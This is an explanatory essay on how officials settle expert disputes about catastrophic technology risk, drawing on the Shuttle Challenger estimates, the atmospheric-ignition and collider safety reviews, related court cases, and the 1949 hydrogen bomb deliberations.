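# How Officials Settle Disputes Between Experts About the Risk of a Dangerous Technology

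## The problem an official faces when experts disagree about a catastrophe

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to build, test or permit a technology while experts disagree about the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Experts have had such disputes over the hydrogen bomb, nuclear reactors, particle colliders, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) and experiments that may make viruses more dangerous, and they are now having one over artificial intelligence. The official who must decide usually has no training in the field, and the experts may not agree for decades.

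The Space Shuttle is an unusually clear case because both sides gave numbers. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He reported both estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, and noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

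Each of those figures is a risk judgment, meaning an expert's estimate, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Adjudication means the steps someone with authority takes to decide how to act on conflicting risk judgments. At NASA, these steps included a Flight Readiness Review before each launch, where officials often accepted a known weakness because earlier flights had survived it.

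A single number can mislead an official who has to act on it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. A reasonable person would answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. The gap between the answers reflects ignorance about the three uncertain faces, and CSET argues that ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk.

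A crux is a point on which the two sides differ and which, if settled, would change one side's conclusion. *Double Crux* (Sabien 2017) describes an ideal case in which two people disagree about A but agree that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. They can then stop arguing about A and investigate B. The shuttle dispute came close to this, and its crux was whether carrying people makes a rocket a thousand times more reliable. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

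The cruxes of a dispute are hard to name in advance. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the points on which their own forecasts would diverge, and the models did worse than a random shuffle. Comparing pairs of finished forecasts revealed many cruxes that the models had missed. People may be better at this, but comparing two experts' finished arguments seems safer than asking each expert what the dispute is about.

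The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened is nearly always inconclusive, so this rule often decides the case.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts can disagree about the facts, the model they use to extrapolate from them, values, or who bears the burden of proof. An official who misidentifies the source of the disagreement will choose the wrong way to resolve it.

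*Policy Making in the Post-Truth World* (Rayner and Sarewitz, 2021) describes a dispute over facts at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste. Scientists disagreed about whether rock 300 metres down contained excess chlorine-36, an isotope left by nuclear weapons tests. If it did, surface water had reached that depth within about 60 years. The shuttle dispute was about the model. NASA did not deny that the 121 failures had happened, but it denied that they applied to the shuttle.

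*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) gives an example of a disagreement about values between Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman questions whether comfort from a machine is worth as much as comfort from a person. He does not contest Kuyda's evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, so further measurements of loneliness would not change his mind.

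People who have the same data can still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The ecologist C. S. Holling studied foresters who had the same scientific information about insects and wildfires but managed their forests differently. Rayner and Sarewitz attribute this to different views of nature. People who think nature recovers from most disturbances want strong proof of damage before restricting anyone, while those who think its balance is delicate want whoever proposes to disturb it to prove that doing so is safe.

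The main source of disagreement varies with the subject. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyze arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast, and traced each disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist to its sources. On the risk to human survival, beliefs about causes made up 40% of the sources, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. Causes and forecasts both belong to the model, so the model accounted for about two-thirds of the dispute. Podcast guests are an unusual sample of experts, and speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the software had to infer them. Still, the result is mildly encouraging, because research can narrow disagreements about causes in a way that it cannot narrow disagreements about values. The scheme has no category for the burden of proof, though two people who share every premise can still disagree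 about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Why a non-expert cannot redo the work

An official could try to judge the question directly or to judge the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls direct judgment extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a large advantage over everyone else. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the second approach in *Experts* (2001), asking how a novice might choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. All five are weaker when the dispute is about an event that has never happened.

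Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can watch the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a polished, quick debater can give the same impression without knowing more. Disputes about an unprecedented catastrophe add the problem of model error, in which an expert may answer every objection while relying on a calculation that is itself wrong.

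Agreement from other experts seems to be more solid evidence, and Goldman works out when it is. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The endorsement multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. If an equally reliable second expert reached the same view independently, that endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises the novice's confidence to 94%. A second expert who always follows the first leaves it at 80%, and so would a hundred such followers. A second expert's agreement adds support only if, given the first expert's opinion, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that this principle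 about independence holds in general.

Experts on a new technology often share a theory whose gaps no accident has yet exposed. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, codenamed Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Waldman's *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (2026), it was twice as powerful as any of the scientists had predicted, because they had overlooked part of the reaction. Counting how many experts held each view beforehand would have given no warning, since every prediction was too low.

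Credentials have much the same weakness. Established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the field's methods and accepted its basic claims, so a credential reflects the judgment of the same community. It shows competence in a field such as nuclear physics or virology, but there is no credential for expertise in the catastrophe itself.

Experts' interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors did. However, the people who know a new technology best are often the ones building it, and their critics' careers or funding may depend on alarm. A bias shared by a whole discipline is even harder for an outsider to detect. Finding a bias also gives an official reason to trust an estimate less, but doesn't provide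 a better estimate.

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Medical forecasts can be checked even sooner. After fallout from the Bravo nuclear test fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, American doctors predicted on 18 March that the men would recover within a month. Japanese doctors doubted it, and one of the crew died on 23 September. When an expert claims that a technology has a 1% chance of destroying a city, or the species, an official has no similar series of past cases to check the claim against, so what may be the best of the five kinds of evidence is also the one the official is most likely to lack.

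Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and the experience of courts suggests that he was not too pessimistic. Judges and juries routinely choose between rival scientists. In one case that reached the US Supreme Court, the dispute was over whether studies of mice, together with disputed data on people, could show that an industrial chemical had caused an electrician's lung cancer. Dillon (2018) reports in *Expertise on Trial* that most of the scholarship finds that judges and jurors fall back on stereotypes and rules of thumb. He proposes employing scientists as officers of the court, with legal authority over some scientific questions. Officials facing dangerous technologies have tried many similar arrangements, changing who takes part or what the experts have to do.

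### What ten quiet years are worth

An official might hope that time will settle the matter. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at one in a million, and ten years pass without incident. If the alarmed expert is right, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.904. If the calm expert is right, it is 0.99999. A judge who began by giving each expert a 50% chance of being right should now give the alarmed one

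0.904 / (0.904 + 0.99999) = 0.475,

or about 47.5%. Ten years of safety have moved the judge by two and a half percentage points. It would take about 293 quiet years to bring the figure down to 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to the shuttle. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a vehicle before Challenger. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, the probability of such a run was still 79%. A judge who started at even odds would therefore have given the engineers a 44% chance of being right. The loss on the 25th flight would have raised that to above 99%, but evidence from a catastrophe comes too late to help with the decision.

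A record can include more than disasters, however. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will show troubles and near failures, as the shuttle's flights had. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, which the designers had never intended. The erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman read the erosion as a sign that something was wrong.

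Near failures help less when they are rare or ambiguous. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that most people, and even most institutions that run a nuclear plant or an airline, will never experience a severe accident, so they learn little about such accidents from daily operation. Waiting to learn more can also make a technology harder to control. The article discusses a dilemma from the historian of science David Collingridge: early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to control it well, and by the time they do, too many people depend on it.

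### Whether more research closes the dispute

Officials usually respond to disagreement between experts by commissioning more science. Rayner and Sarewitz argue that this can make matters worse, and their best evidence is Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site. Over 30 years, estimates of how fast water moves through the rock there ranged from 0.1 to 40 millimetres a year. The waste would stay dry for thousands of years at the low end of that range, but might not at the high end. Scientists tried to narrow the range by looking for chlorine-36, which they had to detect at parts per 10 billion. Three laboratories got contradictory results, and the uncertainty grew. Supporters and opponents of the site could both cite the science. Rayner and Sarewitz say that disputes of this kind combine uncertainty with urgent decisions, high stakes and disagreement about values, and that research addresses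 only the uncertainty.

Rayner and Sarewitz's other main example is weaker. It concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A 1979 report gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and a large assessment in 2020 gave 2.6 to 3.9°C with 66% probability. They treat this as almost no progress for four decades of work. But the range shrank by more than half, though the comparison is rough because the 1979 range had no probability attached.

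Some disputes did end. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern with pollution, in which advocates of control lose at first and then win as the harm grows and engineers show that they can reduce it cheaply. Estimated deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. This pattern is a fair reply to Rayner and Sarewitz, but it covers harms that occur every year through well-understood chemistry. The article counts it as a success only where nature can absorb the harm without suddenly collapsing. It attributes success in nuclear power and aviation to operators building in layers of precaution without first settling how likely a disaster was.

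A dispute can also end without anyone learning the truth. In 1988 the US Geological Survey estimated the country's recoverable natural gas at 254 trillion cubic feet, while the gas industry, which wanted deregulation, said 400 trillion. The Survey then brought industry and academic experts into its assessment. By 1995 the official figure was 1,075 trillion, more than twice the industry's earlier figure, and the dispute had ended. Rayner and Sarewitz present this as a success, though they grant that the accuracy of the new figure was "unknowable".

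### Five tests of a procedure

An official may well be satisfied once a dispute is closed. Five further questions help to show whether the procedure found the truth or only sidelined the objectors, and they are the same for a secret committee, a residents' panel or a public hearing.

1. Did the procedure pin down the crux? Experts can exchange papers for years without naming the point that would change anyone's mind. Someone at NASA had only to ask why a crew should make a booster more reliable.
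2. Did it bring new evidence? A measurement counts, and so does a calculation that nobody had done before. Another summary of the same papers does not.
3. Could it have changed the decision? This depends on when the procedure reported and to whom. A review that starts after the official has made up their mind may be excellent science and still have no effect.
4. Did it keep dissent on record and unpunished? A dissenter is an expert whose risk judgment is opposed to the one the deciding body is acting on, whether more or less alarmed. If dissenters pay for speaking, the next ones keep quiet, and the agreement that remains is worth little for the reason Goldman gives: the experts' opinions are no longer independent.
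5. What did later evidence show? Occasionally a disaster answers this, as it did for NASA's managers. More often nothing happens, which is weak evidence at best, and the informative findings concern the crux: whether the feared mechanism exists, and how often it operates.

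## Checking the calculation: the burning atmosphere and particle colliders

The simplest procedure is to handle the question within the project. When somebody suggests a way the work could cause a catastrophe, the institution running it asks specialists to show by calculation that it cannot. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project did this when one of them wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Two particle physics laboratories did it half a century later, when members of the public feared that new machines might destroy the Earth. Each time the specialists found no danger, and as far as anyone can tell they were right. But some of their arguments were wrong, so the good outcomes are weaker evidence for the procedure than they seem.

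### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists at Berkeley, California, were working on how to build an atomic bomb. One day Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb heated the air enough to fuse some nuclei, the extra heat might fuse more, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told this story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

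Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run Los Alamos, called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked out how often two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and react. He found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and by his account the result quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later assigned a fuller analysis to Emil Konopinski, whom Bethe considered a very good calculator.

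The best-known version of that treatment is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, so LA-602 may not give exactly the reasoning that Los Alamos relied on for the test.

The calculation compares how fast a heated region of air gains energy from fusing nitrogen with how fast it loses energy as radiation. Electrons in the region give off this radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and it escapes because air is transparent to it. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, in which every direct hit between two nuclei produced a reaction and each reaction released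 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).

Even then the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. They found this disquieting, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. If a far larger bomb did, radiation crossing the large ball of hot air would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

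They left three doubts open. A more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself even though the kind they had analysed could not. A reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a shock and radioactive contamination worldwide. Their argument was also complicated and had little experimental support, so they thought further work highly desirable. Much later, in 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out a self-sustaining explosion in the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

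### Compton's acceptable risk

Compton's part is much less certain. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. According to Buck, Compton had set a limit on the acceptable probability of igniting the atmosphere and went ahead because the calculated probability was slightly below it. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) gives it as three in a million, nine times as large.

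Bethe rejected the figure twice, on different grounds. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton did give Buck the figure, because he knows of no attempt by Compton to correct such a damaging story. Whoever is right, the number cannot have come from the physics, because nothing in LA-602 yields a probability.

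The physicists settled among themselves whether the atmosphere could ignite, but passed little of their confidence on to the officials above them. Compton, who had authority over the work, heard the alarm from Oppenheimer in person. According to Bethe, he never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, and went on worrying. James Conant, another senior administrator, watched the Trinity flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

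### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who was worried that a new collider might create black holes. The machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won the Nobel Prize, replied that the black hole scenario was not credible but that the collider might conceivably make strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself, possibly until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but newspapers reported on the idea. According to *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article (Johnson 2009), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists,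 including Wilczek, for a report that month.

In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the four gave two reasons for confidence that the collider was safe. First, theory suggested that dangerous strangelets do not exist and that colliding heavy nuclei would be a poor way to make them if they did. The second was the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been striking the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would already have destroyed the Moon.

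Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made a similar argument from the rate at which stars explode. They put the risk from ten years of RHIC at less than 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the conclusion does not follow from the bound. A bound of 2 in 100 million per decade is 2 in a billion per year, which comes to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years, so the bound did not rule out that RHIC would probably destroy the Earth in that time.

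The Brookhaven committee made a subtler mistake. On its most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk from RHIC was below about 1 in 10,000, and the first version of the report described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at what had gone wrong. On those assumptions, if *p* is the probability that RHIC destroys the Earth, and *p* is small, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000*p* dangerous strangelets on the Moon so far. The Moon's chance of having survived is then

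e^(−10,000*p*).

If catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's survival would be extremely unlikely, and the committee may have found that reassuring. But if *p* is 1 in 10,000, the exponent is −1 and the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

Kent then asked how small a bound would have to be. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The committee's revised cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. British rules on nuclear waste limited the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million. Scaling that standard up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called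 it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, though insurers and safety regulators routinely do such calculations.

Kent criticised the claim that the astronomical evidence was reassuring by itself, but he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. A bound is only an upper limit on the risk, and he granted that the risk is zero if current theory is right. After his criticism, the Brookhaven committee dropped the claim and relied on theory. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version of the committee's report. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

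### Black holes at CERN

The Brookhaven reviewers had dismissed black holes because no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. Two years later, in 2001, Steven Giddings and other theorists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), might make a black hole every second. CERN's reviewers accepted this in 2003 but argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Most physicists expect this radiation to exist, though nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped persuade them, co-wrote a paper that called its existence an open question. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now needed a safety argument that did not depend on evaporation.

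*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) again used cosmic rays to assess the risk. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, which is about 100,000 times as many collisions as in the LHC's whole programme.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a weak point in the comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet almost head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the CERN group, therefore looked for something dense enough to stop the fast ones. Ordinary stars were not dense enough, and the strong magnetic fields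 of neutron stars might slow the incoming cosmic rays too much. They chose eight white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, these stars should have been destroyed long ago.

This work was new and careful, but the wording became stronger as it passed through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on their paper, said there was "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then said the work excluded any possibility of danger. It cited the survival of the Sun as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had explained why the survival of ordinary stars could not settle the question.

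Two critics made detailed objections. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole from the LHC might consume the Earth in a little over five years. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a specialist in gravity at a Max Planck institute, to comment, and he found the argument invalid and inconsistent. The objections of Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, were harder to dismiss. Using a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, he argued that a black hole near the collider might release energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second, yet do no such harm to a white dwarf. He also objected that Giddings and Mangano had assumed a minimum size for black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf without stopping.

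Giddings and Mangano replied to the first objection within 19 days, accusing Plaga of applying a formula inconsistently, which he denied. Casadio and Harms, who had built the model Plaga used, then published a paper with a colleague arguing that the LHC posed no such danger. Their rejection of his use of the model counts for a good deal. The objection about size had received no reply by the end of 2009, when Johnson was writing. It may well have been wrong, but the exchange ended without an explanation from anyone at CERN, and the objection bore directly on a central question, whether white dwarfs would stop every kind of black hole that the LHC could make.

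### What the courts decided

Opponents of the LHC had gone to court by the spring of 2008, months before Plaga's paper appeared. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights turned down a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho tried to stop CERN's collider by suing the US government, which had helped to pay for it. They argued that American law required an environmental impact statement before the collider could start. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), finding that the American share in the project was too small for that law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it should be settled through politics. On appeal, a group of nuclear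 physicists that included two Nobel laureates filed a brief through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), complaining that the plaintiffs had misrepresented the group's earlier submission as supporting their case.

The appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner had no standing to sue because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if it were, the court reasoned, the government's failure to write an environmental statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth, since the United States did not control CERN.

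In these rulings, the courts decided who could sue whom and did not assess the physics. A judge who wanted to hear the evidence would first have had to find a way around the rules on who could sue. In effect, the rulings put the burden of proof on the critics and required them to show an injury, which nobody can do before a catastrophe happens.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an honest and skilled checker may make a mistake, and this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. What an official needs is

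P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A better calculation that lowered the reported figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total risk.

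Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess that the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. The rate may be lower in physics, but the CERN theorists' strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The RHIC arguments also contained a flaw besides those Kent found. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed one. Their corrected bound on the risk was still very low, below 10⁻¹² a year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years.

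All this makes very small probabilities hard to take literally. CERN published no probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That may be a fair estimate if the physics is right, but the total risk is that small only if the chance of a relevant mistake is just as small.

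The formula also has a weakness, because P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is hard to estimate. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't change the actual danger. If Konopinski had dropped a factor of two, the atmosphere would have been no more likely to ignite. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a hundred million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, almost the same as the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this chance is for the LHC. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They want an argument for that before anyone assumes it, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that the LHC is dangerous.

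A second argument helps if it still holds when the first fails, and Ord and colleagues thought the LHC review did well in this respect. Its first argument was that black holes evaporate. If they do not, the same failure of theory would probably also stop them from losing their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, with visible results. The review relies on its argument from white dwarfs only if that fails too. Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the review should settle the question.

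Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose fallout reached the Lucky Dragon, is a real example of this kind of error. The designers, specialists at Los Alamos who knew that mistakes could kill, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy.

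Bravo also shows the limits of the method in LA-602. Taking the worst value for each known quantity protects against bad measurements, but not against a reaction that nobody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look for other reactions, such as those with hydrogen in steam rising from the sea, and they admitted that a different kind of burning might exist. The Bravo yield was about two to four times the prediction. An error that large would have eliminated their narrowest safety factor, 1.6, although that factor applied only at temperatures no bomb could produce.

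### Insiders as checkers

Checking the calculation does well on the first two of the five tests. It turned a vague fear into a definite question, such as whether hot nitrogen gains energy faster than it loses it, and produced calculations that nobody had done before. It does worse on the other three, mostly because of who did the checking and when.

The physicists who checked the calculations had the necessary knowledge but also a great deal to lose. Particle physicists remembered that Congress had cancelled an American collider in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it. Four of the five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, though Johnson says all five did. One of them, John Ellis, told CERN staff in August 2008 that he wanted to give them "ammunition" for persuading others, and called the critics "nuts". Francesco Calogero, a physicist who took the strangelet question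 seriously, had seen the same attitude over RHIC, complaining in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had discussed it with cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively.

Insiders raised several of these doubts, so it would be too simple to conclude that outsiders should have done the work. Teller, an insider, raised the fear about the atmosphere, and theorists in the field, including Giddings and Unruh, undermined the early assurances about black holes. Kent is also a theoretical physicist, and CERN helped to fund his critique. These people were alike in that no laboratory had asked them for a verdict in time for a start-up date. Rössler, the outsider with the most alarming forecast, seems to have been wrong.

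Kent proposed agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, starting the research years before the experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he added that someone should be assigned to attack the safety case. Ord and colleagues also recommend a second team of devil's advocates. Neither laboratory set one up, though it would have cost very little compared with a collider.

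Whether a check could change anything depended on its timing. In 1942 the bomb had not been built, and the project might have stopped if Bethe had found that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By 2008 CERN had built the LHC for about $10 billion and was weeks from switching it on. Plaga had asked only that CERN raise the energy in small steps. An electrical fault that September shut the LHC down for more than a year and led CERN to decide to restart it at no more than half its design energy, which partly met Plaga's request.

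Ellis had also told his audience that they would know the safety group was right within a few weeks of the LHC starting. They could not have known that so soon, because by Giddings and Mangano's figures a stable black hole in a world with one extra dimension might take 300,000 years or more to consume the Earth. A few quiet weeks, or even decades, would be almost no evidence against one. The evidence on strangelets is better. Measurements at RHIC matched a simple model of how collisions produce particles, and on that model the LHC should make strangelets, if they exist at all, even more rarely than RHIC does.

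## A small committee deciding in secret: the hydrogen bomb

Physicists could settle among themselves whether a bomb can ignite the air, but whether a country should build a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima is not a question of physics. President Harry Truman decided it in the winter of 1949–50, about four months after it became urgent, and very few people knew he was considering it. The committee he appointed to advise him had three members and met twice, and the meeting at which he accepted its recommendation lasted seven minutes.

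The urgency came from the first Soviet atomic bomb test, which Truman announced on 23 September 1949. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviets would need four or five years to get that far, and the test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. But Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that many officials and members of Congress had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and the news shocked them.

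One possible response was a weapon that physicists called the Super. The atomic bombs of 1945 released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would use a fission bomb to make nuclei of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and designers could keep adding more, so the weapon's explosive power had no natural upper limit. Edward Teller had promoted the idea since 1942, but few others gave it much time. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

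On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss called for a hydrogen bomb program as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. The commission asked its panel of outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee, for advice.

### What the scientific advisers wrote

Eight of the panel's nine members met in Washington at the end of October, with Robert Oppenheimer as chair. The others were the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; and two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. They heard from diplomats, physicists and generals. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the Super's chief value would be "psychological".

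The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more fission weapons. It wanted the commission to study ways of making more bomb material, adapt atomic bombs for the battlefield and continue work on the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its yield. The members did not oppose research on fusion.

They then turned to the Super. All eight agreed that nobody could be confident in a design without building and exploding it, and that it might take many tests to find one that worked or to show that none would. But they believed an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Critics later suggested that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. York replies that the forecast was about as positive as it could have been, given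 what anyone knew in 1949.

No member would endorse developing the Super with high priority. All eight hoped that the world could avoid the weapon, and all thought it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They disagreed about what the United States should promise instead, and set out their views in two annexes.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The second range is smaller because the area destroyed grows only as the two-thirds power of the energy:

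1,000^(2/3) = 100, and 100^(2/3) ≈ 22.

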